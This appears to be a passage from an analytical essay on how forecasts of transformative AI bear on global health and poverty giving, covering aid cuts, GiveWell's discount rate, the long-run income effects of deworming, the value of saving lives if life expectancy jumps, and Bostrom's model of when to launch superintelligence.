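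The World Bank finds that developing countries' mix of jobs explains only part of their lag in adopting AI, so electricity, training and local-language data could help narrow it. If jobs explained most of the lag, better internet access would not close it, because a farmer has little use for a tool that writes reports. We can learn little from this lag about how fast an AI-discovered medicine would spread, since a patient can take it without using AI.

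### Health, government and jobs

A 2026 Rethink Priorities study by Jamie Elsey and Ruby Emerson examines whether AI would help with the problems that keep countries poor. It draws on three schools of development economics, which emphasise geography, institutions and trade.

AI looks most promising against geographic problems such as tropical disease, heat and poor soil. It could help find treatments, breed crops that survive drought and improve weather forecasts. In earlier research, Rethink Priorities found that weather forecasts sent by text message had raised crop yields by up to 66% in sub-Saharan Africa. But to put a new technology to use, countries need skills, institutions and infrastructure, which economists call absorptive capacity. People can become better off without their economy growing much faster. The Kenyan mobile payment service M-Pesa reduced poverty and helped families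 cope with bad years, but the evidence that mobile money raised productivity across the economy is much weaker.

AI's effects on institutions depend on who governs. A competent government can use AI to detect tax fraud or monitor public contracts, while a repressive one can use it to watch its citizens and control what they read, which may cost less than winning their support with schools and hospitals. Automation could also weaken people's bargaining power. Rulers have often invested in their people because they needed productive workers, and they may invest less if machines can do the work. Demand for minerals used in AI hardware can also fund repressive governments, because much of the supply is in badly governed places. After Myanmar's 2021 military coup, for example, a boom in unregulated rare earth mining helped finance the regime.

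According to Rethink Priorities, the greatest threat to economic growth comes through trade. Factories have been a reliable route out of poverty partly because manufacturing productivity in poor countries tends to catch up with that in rich countries, even where institutions are weak. If robots make clothes as cheaply in Ohio as workers do in Dhaka, companies have less reason to build the next factory in Bangladesh. Call centres and basic programming offered some countries another route, but AI can increasingly do that work too. Manufacturing was already becoming a less effective route before AI, since its gains between 1990 and 2018 came mostly in formal firms and did little for the wider economy.

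The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) is more hopeful about jobs. It reports that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in LMICs at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries, and could make another 16.2% of jobs in LMICs meaningfully more productive. These figures don't rule out the threat to manufacturing, because a sewing job that a chatbot can't do could still disappear if a company moves production to an automated factory abroad.

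Rethink Priorities concludes that the optimistic case holds only if geography is the main thing holding poor countries back, AI leaves their institutions no worse, and manufacturing remains open to them or is replaced by something as good. It doubts all three. But these are conditions for lasting economic growth, and a malaria vaccine could save a child in a country that met none of them. The study therefore gives more reason to expect continuing poverty than continuing malaria. It also does not cover superintelligence, so it does not settle what would happen if AI made the world many times richer.

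### Four scenarios for funders

Coefficient Giving takes both the potential benefits and the threats seriously. Its call for proposals describes four ways AI might change health and poverty, each of which would require different preparation.

| Scenario | What would then limit progress | Possible preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed biomedical progress: AI delivers decades of medical advances in a few years | Approval and distribution, especially to the poor | Agree on patents and access for drugs that AI discovers |
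| Shifted research bottlenecks: AI speeds up drug design much more than testing | Trials, regulatory review and manufacturing | Build trial sites and train regulators in LMICs |
| Explosive growth: AI makes it technically possible to end poverty quickly | Political support for aid and ways of getting money to people | Design schemes that increase aid as AI's gains appear |
| A lost rung of the development ladder: automation closes off factory and service exports | Jobs and tax revenue | Redesign taxes and cash transfers |

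The scenarios can overlap. A country could gain access to excellent new medicines in the same decade that it lost its garment factories, leaving it with less tax revenue to buy the medicines. Coefficient Giving doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, and it leaves catastrophes to a separate fund.

The value of a clinic built today depends heavily on the scenario. In the compressed progress scenario, some of its treatments eventually become redundant. In the lost rung scenario, its patients are poorer and less able to pay for care elsewhere. The call offers $10 million to $30 million for all this preparation, which is 1% to 3% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving allocated for 2026 to GiveWell's recommendations, which help people now.

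### Who would pay

Some inventions can reach poor people without donors. Mobile phones spread across Africa because people wanted them and could buy them individually. AI advice for farmers or shopkeepers could spread the same way if it were cheap enough. Markets do much less to provide treatments to people who can't afford them, or to develop treatments for diseases that mainly affect such people.

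Governments in rich countries have often filled that gap, but they are now giving much less. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), aid fell by 23.1% after inflation in 2025, the largest drop on record. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) forecasts a further 6.9% fall in 2026, to the lowest level since 2014.

Health aid is falling fastest. The OECD projects that it will drop by 29% to 46% between 2024 and 2026, with cuts of up to 60% for malaria and 57% for tuberculosis. These breakdowns are estimates because detailed 2025 figures are not yet available. In Malawi, where about 60% of health spending comes from abroad, the OECD expects health aid from individual donor countries to halve. These cuts threaten the programmes that would have to deliver a new malaria vaccine, so they could lengthen the delay between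 discovering a vaccine and getting it to poor people, even as AI speeds up discovery.

Private donors may replace some of the money. Coefficient Giving expects "potentially billions in new philanthropic capital" in the coming years and wonders whether there will be enough good plans to spend it on. Health aid is set to fall by $5 billion to $8 billion a year between 2024 and 2026, so new giving on that scale might do little more than offset the decline.

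Redistributing AI's profits could raise far more. The OECD projects that donor countries will give $152 billion in 2026, or 0.23% of their national income, and that the share will fall to 0.21% by 2028. If AI made those countries ten times richer, even 0.21% would be about $1.4 trillion a year. Shared among the 6.8 billion people who now live in low- and middle-income countries, that is roughly $200 each, or a tenth of sub-Saharan Africa's current income per person.

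Rich countries could already give more than they do. The OECD calculates that aid would have risen by 1.4% in 2026 if donors had kept giving the same share of their income as the year before. Instead, they chose to cut aid, partly to reduce their deficits and spend more on defence. Greater wealth would make aid easier to afford, but it wouldn't remove those motives for cutting it.

Poor countries would also struggle to tax the profits, because more than 90% of the most advanced AI computing capacity is in the United States and China. Proposals for sharing the gains are at an early stage. Coefficient Giving suggests paying a small team to design an international institution that would ensure AI's benefits reach the global poor. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies offer the benefits of powerful AI to countries that support its strategy for promoting democracy. People under a hostile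 dictatorship that refused the offer might then wait the longest, although they would have had no say in the decision.

### What a lag does to the value of a clinic

Suppose a donor builds a clinic today that would deliver the same benefit every year for 40 years, but that becomes completely redundant once AI's benefits reach the village, *d* years after transformative AI arrives. The clinic is certain to be useful for the first *d* years. In any later year *t*, it is still useful only if AI had not arrived by year *t* − *d*, which has probability e^(−λ(t − d)).

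The table shows how much of its value the clinic keeps at a 4% discount rate under three hazard rates: the panel's, the one used in earlier examples, and Metaculus's.

| Hazard per year | No lag | 5-year lag | 25-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 75% | 82% | 97% |
| 3.8% | 61% | 72% | 96% |
| 12% | 31% | 48% | 90% |

If AI's benefits take 5 years to reach the global poor, the clinic's value depends heavily on the forecast of when AI arrives, and a donor who trusts Metaculus should value the clinic at about half of what it would be worth without AI. If the benefits take 25 years, the same donor should reduce the clinic's value by only a tenth. A programme whose own benefits end within 20 years would then need no discount, however soon AI arrives.

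The benefits would reach the village gradually. Suppose half of the clinic's work became redundant five years after transformative AI arrived, roughly in line with Amodei's estimate, and the other half after twenty-five. At a hazard of 3.8%, the clinic would keep 84% of its value, so a donor who accepts Amodei's view of how fast medicine could spread should still be willing to pay 84% as much for it as a donor who expects no transformative AI.

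## Child health, schooling and future earnings

Some programmes for children yield little for years and then raise their earnings throughout working life. Analysts value such programmes by estimating how much more the children will earn as adults and discounting each year's gain. Coefficient Giving says that global health donors have historically assumed relative continuity with the past, and a forecast of wages forty years ahead relies heavily on that assumption.

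Deworming is the clearest example. Charities give schoolchildren cheap pills against parasitic worms without testing each child first. Few infected children become seriously ill or die, so GiveWell counts the benefit mainly as higher income in adulthood.

### What the Kenyan trial found

The evidence on income comes largely from one trial in Kenya, in which some pupils received two to three more years of deworming than others. Hamory, Miguel and colleagues (2021), in *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming*, followed the pupils into adulthood. An earlier version, *Twenty Year Economic Impacts of Deworming* (2020), reports that those with the extra years consumed 14% more as adults, earned 13% more per hour and worked 9% more hours outside farming. Most of the gains went to men and to people who were older when the programme began. Because the pills cost so little, a conservative estimate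 of the return to society was 37% a year.

GiveWell estimates that deworming raises later income by only 1.4%. Cohen explains in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* that its researchers got a gain of about 11% from the pooled follow-up surveys, but adjusted it down because they would have guessed about 1% without the trial. They assume that the gain starts eight years after treatment, when the child begins work, and lasts 40 years, which for a child treated in 2026 means from 2034 until the 2070s. At a 4% discount rate, half of the value comes by about 2046.

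The gain may not last that long. In GiveWell's figures it was about 26% ten years after treatment, 20% after fifteen and 7% after twenty. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* calculates that the effect fades by 12% a year, which would remove 60% of the total benefit. Cohen replies that the estimates are imprecise, that the surveys measured income in different ways, and that some participants were still at school during the first survey. He also reviewed ten studies of other childhood programmes and conditions. The effect on income shrank over time in three, grew in two and was mixed in five. GiveWell gave the interpretation that the effect fades a weight of one half and cut its estimate by 10%.

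These disagreements affect the estimated value of deworming at least as much as most views about AI do. GiveWell has discounted the trial's result by 87%, and another survey of the same people could change the estimate again.

### How GiveWell reached 4%

GiveWell (2020) built its discount rate from three parts:

- 1.7% because people will be richer later, so a given percentage gain in income will matter less to them.
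- 1.4% for "temporal uncertainty", the chance that something unforeseen prevents the benefit. Its examples are catastrophe, political instability and major changes in economic structure.
- 0.9% for benefits of having money sooner that the model otherwise leaves out, such as less stress and better nutrition, which may build on each other over time.

GiveWell added nothing for impatience, either the donors' or the recipients'.

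The last two figures rest largely on judgement. One researcher chose the 1.4% based on his sense of how often such events happen. The 0.9% was a compromise between two colleagues. In *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, Kudymowa and Hu quote an email from one of the colleagues, who recalls that the figure had been 1.9% and that he had wanted to cut it to zero. The other colleague persuaded him to keep about half. She would have preferred an overall rate of 6%, though she considered 4% reasonable.

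GiveWell was still using a 4% discount rate in mid-2023. It may have changed the rate since, but donors can check the current one in GiveWell's public workbook and enter their own.

GiveWell does not appear to have published a view on when transformative AI will arrive. In *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid*, from December 2025, its researchers answer questions about an uncertain future, but they discuss aid cuts and do not mention AI. This omission is only weak evidence of what they think. Coefficient Giving does take AI into account in its spending plans, but its leaders disagree about how soon to expect transformative AI.

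### The proposal to raise the rate

In 2022 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that 1.4% was too low because temporal uncertainty should cover major economic changes such as transformative AI. Ajeya Cotra had recently estimated a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2040, then 18 years away, which implies the 3.8% annual hazard used in earlier examples. That is 2.4 percentage points more than GiveWell's whole allowance. The post rounded the difference up to 3 points to leave room for wars, pandemics and other surprises, giving a total rate of 7%. The median date in a survey of AI researchers was 2059, which implies an annual hazard of 1.9% and a total rate of about 5%.

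According to the post, a 7% discount rate cuts deworming's value by 45–46% and a 5% rate cuts it by 19%. A steady income gain that starts after eight years and lasts forty loses almost the same amounts, 45% and 19%, so later income must make up nearly all of deworming's value in GiveWell's model. GiveWell also credits malaria and vitamin A programmes with raising adult earnings, but those programmes save lives as well, so the same change affects them less. If later income made up a third of a programme's value, a 7% rate would lower the total by 15%.

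Two reviews of GiveWell's rate reached more modest conclusions. The charity evaluator SoGive, whose work Kudymowa and Hu summarise, made separate estimates for nuclear weapons, geopolitical instability, pandemics, AI and other risks. These added up to 2.3% a year instead of 1.4%, though SoGive was very unsure of the 2.3%. It tentatively recommended an overall rate of 4.8%.

Kudymowa and Hu, who wrote their review for Rethink Priorities with GiveWell's funding, tentatively kept the 1.4%. They had spent little time on it and had low confidence in it, but found it roughly in line with other organisations' figures, which ranged from 0.1% to 2.3%. This is weak support for the 1.4%, because most of those figures cover only extinction or other catastrophes, while GiveWell's is also meant to cover changes that leave everyone alive but make a benefit disappear. Kudymowa and Hu recommended raising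 the overall rate to 4.3% for reasons unrelated to AI. They expected slightly faster growth in poor countries and corrected a small error in the calculation.

The table shows how much each rate would change the value of deworming's income gain.

| Discount rate | Where it comes from | Value compared with GiveWell's 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | Kudymowa and Hu, if GiveWell valued income consistently | 147% |
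| 4.3% | Kudymowa and Hu, main recommendation | 94% |
| 4.8% | SoGive | 84% |
| 5% | 2022 proposal, using the survey | 81% |
| 6% | One of GiveWell's two researchers | 67% |
| 7% | 2022 proposal, using Cotra's date | 55% |

If the gain fades by 12% a year, as the Happier Lives Institute calculates, raising the discount rate from 4% to 7% removes 31% of the value instead of 45%. More of the benefit then comes early, so AI can remove less of it.

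*GiveWell misuses discount rates*, a companion to the 2022 post, argues that GiveWell should calculate deworming's value at each plausible discount rate and average the results, for the reason Weitzman gave. This raises the estimated value of deworming. If 2% and 6% are equally likely, for instance, the average is 12% higher than the value at 4%. Rethink Priorities considered the point valid but had agreed with GiveWell to leave it out of the review.

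A 7% rate could have changed real decisions. GiveWell estimated in 2022 that deworming did 12 to 19 times as much good per dollar as cash transfers, and a 45% cut would leave 7 to 10 times. GiveWell's bar for funding a programme was then ten, so most deworming charities would have missed it. This year GiveWell lowered the bar to six, and on those old estimates they would pass. (Cash transfers have some later benefits too, so the multiple would fall by slightly less than 45%.)

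SoGive's *Economic losers* reduces the multiple to between 6 and 10 without assuming anything about transformative AI, mainly because healthier workers may win jobs that other people would otherwise have had. This doubt about the labour market lowers deworming's estimated value about as much as accepting Cotra's date and assuming that AI ends the benefit completely. The two concerns could also reinforce each other, because if AI leaves fewer good jobs, more of one worker's gain may come at another's expense.

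### What a percentage gain is worth after a boom

The 2022 proposal treats the whole income gain as lost when AI arrives. OscarD, the grantmaker who wrote it under that name, has since said that he expects deworming to become much less valuable, because by then everyone will be dead or rich, or medical research will at least have advanced enormously. In *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health*, a participant similarly expects rapid growth to make deworming much less attractive. Extinction would end the benefit, but greater wealth alone might not reduce it.

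GiveWell measures income gains as changes in the logarithm of income, so equal percentage gains count equally. If welfare follows the logarithm of income, a 10% raise adds ln(1.1), or about 0.095, to anyone's welfare. The raise is $100 for someone earning $1,000 a year and $1,000 for someone earning $10,000, but each dollar matters a tenth as much to the richer person. The earlier calculation gave an ℓ of 0.9 for a family that became ten times richer because it assumed that schooling would still add the same number of dollars to their income. If schooling instead adds the same percentage, ℓ is zero.

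The result depends on η, from the earlier discounting formula. At income *c*, an extra dollar is worth *c*^(−η), and a 1% raise brings *c*/100 dollars, so the raise's value is proportional to *c*^(1−η). When income grows at a rate *g*, that value falls by (η − 1)*g* a year. It stays constant if η is 1, and falls by about 1.8% a year if η is 1.59 and growth is 3%. GiveWell's 1.7% comes from this calculation, apart from a small error that Kudymowa and Hu corrected.

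But GiveWell sets η at 1 when it values income gains, because this is convenient, and at 1.59 when it sets the discount rate. Kudymowa and Hu warn that this risks discounting future benefits by more than the evidence warrants, though they did not review which value is right. If η is 1 throughout, the 1.7% disappears, the discount rate falls to 2.3%, and deworming is worth 47% more. If η is 1.59, a boom that raised incomes tenfold would make a 10% raise worth 74% less.

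With η at 1, the result depends on how people earn their income after AI arrives. Suppose a childhood programme raises a worker's earnings from $1,000 to $1,100 a year, and AI later raises the typical income to $10,000. Three cases lead to very different results.

In the first case, people still do the work and AI makes each of them ten times more productive. The healthier worker still earns 10% more than others.

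In the second case, pay comes to depend much less on health and skill. AI might help the weakest workers most, or machines might take over the tasks at which healthier or better-schooled people used to excel. The worker's pay advantage shrinks from 10% to 2%.

In the third, wages do not change, but everyone receives $9,000 a year from the government or from a share in AI companies' profits. The programme still adds $100 to the worker's wages, but this is now only 1% of their income.

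| After AI arrives | Income without the programme | Income with it | ℓ | Share of the programme's value that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay rises in proportion | $10,000 | $11,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Pay depends less on health and skill | $10,000 | $10,200 | 0.79 | 54% |
| Transfers become most of income | $10,000 | $10,100 | 0.90 | 48% |

The last column uses deworming's timing, a discount rate of 2.3% and a hazard of 3.8% a year. With these assumptions, about 42% of the value comes before AI arrives, and ℓ applies only to the other 58%. If AI took fifteen more years to change pay and transfers in Kenya, the programme would keep 74% of its value in the third case instead of 48%.

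In the third case, the programme's income gain disappears, but the child has $10,000 a year anyway. A worse possibility is that the child grows up to have no job and receive no transfers. The programme again adds nothing to income, because there are no wages for it to raise, and this time the person is poor. A donor who fears this outcome has reason to discount deworming heavily, but also to help the same person in another way, such as by giving them land or savings.

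### Counting the same growth twice

A donor can easily discount for AI-driven growth more than once. Suppose a donor accepts that welfare follows the logarithm of income and believes that AI will lead to the first case. On these assumptions, growth does not reduce the benefit of deworming, so the right rate is 2.3%. But the donor starts with GiveWell's 4%, which already includes 1.7 points for growth, and adds 3 points because AI will make everyone rich. At the resulting 7%, deworming seems to be worth only 37% of its value at 2.3%.

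A donor who sets η at 1.59 needs to allow for growth, but only once. Raising the growth forecast from 3% to 6% a year to reflect AI increases that part of the discount rate from 1.8% to 3.5%. Also applying the 74% loss after a tenfold rise in income would count the same growth twice. It is better to leave *g* at the growth rate expected without AI and account for an AI boom in ℓ, because a boom that arrives on an uncertain date does not much resemble steady growth.

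The 1.4% for temporal uncertainty can cause a similar problem because it may already include some allowance for AI, though GiveWell has not said how much. A donor who adds a separate hazard for AI would first need to decide how much of the 1.4% to keep for other events.

### Schooling and early childhood

The same method works for other programmes that raise adult earnings, but the younger the child, the more of the benefit comes after AI arrives. The table gives the share of the value that comes before AI arrives, under three of the hazards used earlier and the same 2.3% discount rate. The timings for all but deworming are illustrative.

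| Programme | Years until earnings rise | Years the gain lasts | Hazard 2.1% | Hazard 3.8% | Hazard 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job training for a teenager | 2 | 45 | 67% | 51% | 19% |
| Deworming for a schoolchild | 8 | 40 | 61% | 42% | 10% |
| Primary school for a six-year-old | 14 | 45 | 52% | 32% | 4% |
| Preschool or nutrition for a toddler | 16 | 45 | 50% | 30% | 3% |

For a donor who trusts the earliest forecast, almost all of the value of a toddler's later earnings therefore depends on ℓ. At the lower hazard rates, between a third and a half of the value of primary school comes before transformative AI arrives, and that share does not depend on how AI affects pay.

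There is more reason to expect a large ℓ in rich countries. Schooling there leads mainly to office and professional jobs, which AI can affect without new machinery, and the World Bank finds that generative AI threatens a much larger share of jobs there than in LMICs. Rich governments already collect taxes and pay benefits on a large scale, so transfers are also more likely to become a large part of income.

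Suppose an extra year of primary school raises adult pay by 10% today, and that transformative AI would reduce this to 4% in a rich country. If the chance of transformative AI arriving is 3.8% a year, the extra schooling is worth 60% of what it would be worth without transformative AI. If transfers also grow to half of people's income, this falls to 46%.

Schooling may lose less of its value in many LMICs. If the premium there falls only from 10% to 8%, a year of school keeps 87% of its value, even if the fall comes as soon as AI arrives. A farmer who works her own land has no employer to replace her, and if schooling helps her choose seed or use fertiliser better, it can continue to do so. The premium could even rise, because an AI adviser on a phone is more useful to someone who can read its answers and judge when they are wrong. If that raised the premium to 15%, a year of school would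 be worth about a third more than without AI.

But schooling in poor countries would raise earnings less if AI closed off factory and call-centre jobs there. Education may raise earnings partly by helping people leave farming for city jobs, and in the Kenyan trial dewormed pupils were 9% more likely to live in urban areas. Without such jobs, people with more schooling could lose much of their earnings advantage. AI's effect depends on what is holding a country back, as Rethink Priorities argues, so a single figure for all LMICs would be misleading.

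The World Bank estimated how many jobs today's AI might replace, not how much more an educated worker will earn in 2050, so we cannot use its estimates to predict which of these outcomes to expect. Even a precise estimate of AI's effect on graduate pay this year would be of little use in predicting the earnings of a six-year-old in Malawi, who will look for a first job around 2040. It therefore makes sense to try a range for ℓ that includes negative values for schooling in LMICs, and a mostly positive range for professional education in rich countries.

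Child programmes also have benefits that do not depend on the child's later pay. A preschool can feed a child and free a parent to work this year. Suppose these immediate benefits make up 30% of its value and later earnings the other 70%. At a hazard of 3.8%, if transfers reduce the earnings gain by 90% after AI arrives, the preschool keeps 56% of its value, compared with 37% for the later earnings alone.

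## Saving lives before a possible jump in life expectancy

A child who survives malaria this year may still be alive when AI transforms medicine. If people alive then have much longer and richer lives, saving the child is worth more than it appears in the usual estimates, which assume an ordinary lifespan. Short AI timelines could therefore raise the value of preventing deaths now, even though they lower the value of much work that takes years to produce benefits.

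### The life-years calculation

Suppose a child saved today would normally live another 60 years, and transformative AI adds two possibilities. There is a 10% chance that everyone dies in year 10, and a 10% chance that new medicine extends the child's remaining life to 150 years. The expected gain from saving the child is then

0.8 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 150 = 64 years

If the medicine extends life to 1,000 years instead, the expected gain is 149 years.

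The expected gain from longer lives exceeds the expected loss from catastrophe in both cases. A 10% chance of losing 50 years subtracts 5 expected years, while the chance of living to 150 adds 9 and the chance of living to 1,000 adds 94. Catastrophe would have to be 1.8 times as likely as the 150-year life to cancel the first gain, and nearly 19 times as likely as the 1,000-year life to cancel the second. But someone who is certain that everyone will die in five years should count saving a child as adding 5 years of life, a twelfth of the usual figure.

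Two-thirds of the 149 years come from an outcome with a one-in-ten chance, and the length of life in that outcome is close to a guess. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses 1,400 years, assuming that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. He considers this estimate conservative because advanced AI could also prevent many accidents and infections. But if war, bad roads or poor clinics kept the yearly risk at 0.5%, people would live 200 years on average, even without ageing.

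### Would the treatment reach the child?

A commenter under *The costs of caution* asks why advanced AI would not be used to extend the lives of the rich, as with earlier gains in productivity. If the child has only a 50% chance of getting the treatment and otherwise lives an ordinary lifespan, the expected gain from saving the child falls from 64 years to 59.5, slightly less than with no AI at all. If people who get the treatment live 1,000 years, the expected gain falls from 149 years to 102.

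A long delay before AI's medicine reaches poor countries does less damage than permanent exclusion, because a child could still live long enough to receive it. Suppose transformative AI has a hazard of 3.8% a year and its medicine takes another 25 years to reach poor countries. A child with 60 years left to live then has a 74% chance of living until it arrives, while an adult with 30 years left has a 17% chance. If the delay is 5 years, the chances are 88% and 61%. These figures leave out the risk of catastrophe, and the medicine might not extend life very far for those it reaches.

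### How much the later years count

The calculation so far counts the child's nine-hundredth year as worth as much as the ninth, and many people would disagree with that. The table shows the value of saving the child under several views, compared with its value under the same view if transformative AI never came.

| How later years count | Life extends to 150 years | Life extends to 1,000 years |
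|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 107% | 248% |
| Extra years add less and less | 102% | 163% |
| Years lose 1% of their value annually | 99% | 104% |
| Years lose 3% of their value annually | 95% | 95% |
| Years beyond the ordinary 60 count for nothing | 92% | 92% |

The second row uses a curve that Bostrom takes from health economics, on which doubling the length of a life adds about 67% to its value. The next two rows apply a time discount rate. Even 1% a year removes nearly all the difference between 150 years and 1,000, and at 3% the small chance of a long life no longer makes up for the chance of catastrophe. Donors who reject this kind of discounting, as GiveWell does, can't use it to make the result less extreme.

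The view in the last row is that a life is complete after about seventy years. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, and that people restored to youthful health would have as much reason to go on living as anyone else. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

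The philosopher Jeff McMahan gives distant years less weight for a different reason. He thinks how bad a death is depends partly on how closely the person who dies is connected, through memory, plans and character, to the person they would have become. A toddler has very weak ties to the person they would be nine centuries later. On his view, the longest futures therefore add much less to the case for saving a toddler than they would at full weight. They add somewhat more to the case for saving a teenager.

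### Small chances of very long lives

A 10% chance is large enough to matter in ordinary decisions, and people insure their houses against much smaller ones. But nothing limits how long the imagined life can be. If a donor includes a 0.1% chance that the person saved will live a million years, the expected gain rises by 1,000 years, more than all the other outcomes combined. The estimate then depends almost entirely on which speculative outcome the donor includes.

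Most people don't treat their own lives this way. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them at once, even with a small bonus for accepting.

The extra years might also be bad. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objects that Bostrom leaves out futures in which a few powerful people control AI and keep everyone else in servitude. If the chance of a good 1,000-year life is 9% instead of 10%, and the other 1% is the chance of a 1,000-year life in which each year is as bad as an ordinary year is good, the expected gain falls from 149 years to 129.

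A cautious donor can calculate the value of saving a life with and without a jump in life expectancy. If the same programme is best in both calculations, the donor doesn't need to decide how much weight to give the possibility of a jump.

### Life-saving and income programmes compared

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nardo argues that people should choose programmes that save lives over programmes that raise incomes, unless they expect advanced AI to be very far off. The post compares spending $5,000 on saving a five-year-old in Zambia from malaria with spending it on a year's salary for each of five families in Kenya. In Nardo's model, the cash is about 2.5 times as valuable as saving the child if there is no superintelligence. Saving the child is about twice as valuable as the cash if superintelligence is 50% likely, and about 23,000 times as valuable if it is certain. On these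 figures, saving the child becomes the better choice once superintelligence is about 25% likely.

The 23,000 figure is misleading. Nardo judges the cash by how much it adds to the welfare of a whole lifetime, so the cash counts for almost nothing if that lifetime is very long and rich. But a meal this year relieves the same hunger however long the person lives. If the cash keeps its full value and Nardo's other figures stay the same, saving the child is better only if the probability of superintelligence is above about 44%, and even if superintelligence is certain, saving the child is only 1.75 times as valuable as giving the cash.

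The next table applies the earlier assumptions to three programmes. It adds up benefits year by year without discounting, and shows each programme's value relative to its value without transformative AI. The deworming figures use GiveWell's timing and a 90% drop in the value of the income gain if AI makes everyone rich in year 10.

| Programme | Extra years count for nothing | Life extends to 150 years | Life extends to 1,000 years |
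|---|---|---|---|
| Saving a child's life | 92% | 107% | 248% |
| Cash spent on food this year | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Deworming, for later income | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Saving lives becomes more valuable relative to deworming in every column. Even if the extra years of life are given no value, the saved child still gets an ordinary lifetime in the richer world, where most of the income gain from deworming is redundant. A donor who had thought deworming 10% better per dollar than saving lives should therefore switch, whatever they believe about life extension. But if pay rises in proportion to everyone's new wealth, deworming keeps about 90% of its value, and the case for switching depends mostly on the extra years.

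Saving lives becomes more attractive relative to cash spent now only if we count the extra years people might live after a jump in life expectancy. So the argument for moving money from slow income programmes to malaria nets is fairly strong, but the argument for moving it from immediate relief to nets is much weaker.

### Treatments that buy a few years

A treatment that only delays death looks better when a cure may come soon. Suppose a patient with kidney failure would live ten more years on dialysis or forty after a transplant, and that AI-driven medicine would offer a complete cure five years after transformative AI arrives. A dialysis patient who is still alive then would get the rest of the forty years.

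| Hazard per year | Chance that the cure comes in time | Expected years on dialysis and after |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 0% | 10 |
| 3.8% | 17% | 15 |
| 12% | 45% | 24 |

If dialysis cost a third as much as a transplant, then without AI, spending the price of one transplant on dialysis would buy 30 years of life, compared with 40 from the transplant. If AI had a 3.8% chance of arriving each year, the same money spent on dialysis would buy about 46 years, and at 12% about 70. Dialysis would gain nothing from AI if the cure took more than ten years to reach the patient after AI arrived. The case for dialysis is therefore much stronger in a city with good hospitals than in a village that may wait decades for the cure.

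Lifelong treatments, such as HIV drugs, also have a lower expected cost if AI might lead to a cure. If transformative AI had a 3.8% chance of arriving each year and led to a cure five years after it arrived, a patient who would otherwise need forty years of drugs would need about 24 on average. A funder who rejected the treatment because of its lifetime cost may have overestimated that cost.

### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

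Bostrom uses the same arithmetic to ask a much larger question: when should humanity launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people? He counts only the interests of people who already exist. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if it goes well. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises their life expectancy when

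(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below about 97%. The threshold is this high almost entirely because of the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then considers a third option, delaying the launch while researchers make AI safer. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% and research reduces it by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But people with 40 years left on average die at a rate of about 2.5% a year, and each person who dies during the wait loses an 80% chance of a very long life. Across the population, that loss is also about two percentage points, so the best delay is short, only eight months.

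The table gives the best delay for several starting risks when safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| Model | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All life-years count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% yearly discount | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount, and life becomes twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
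| The same, but extra years add less and less | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after the first capable systems exist, because researchers can then test them. The practical advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by pushing the work into secret military projects, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

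In an earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people should accept a higher one.

The answer depends largely on whose lives are counted. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* describes Bostrom's earlier reasoning, in which a future of more than 10²³ lives makes even a tiny cut in extinction risk worth more than billions of lives saved by faster progress. In the LessWrong discussion, Oliver Habryka objects that, under the new analysis, every past generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. Jan Kulveit adds that counting life-years leaves out other things that people alive now want, such as for the world not to end. Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the view as a complete ethics, but thinks it may be one part of a more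 plausible one.

Another reader reran the basic model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk and the same rate of safety progress, the best delay rises from eight months to 11 years, and those people still expect to live about 1,000 years. Bostrom's case for speed therefore weakens quickly if people care even moderately about future generations.

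In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that most people would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's model for a thousand-year life. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the claim that delay leads to more deaths. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that rushing would kill the same sick and elderly people it was meant to save. The disagreement is mainly about how large the risk is. In Bostrom's basic model, if the starting risk is 99%, it is also best to wait about 16 years if safety improves by a tenth each year, and never to launch if safety doesn't improve.

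Lower death rates would also reduce the harm of waiting. If people had 80 years left on average instead of 40, the best delay in the basic model at a 20% risk would be 6.6 years instead of eight months. One donor's malaria nets barely change the world's death rate, but Bostrom agrees in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would strengthen the case for a later launch.

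## Training researchers and building scientific institutions

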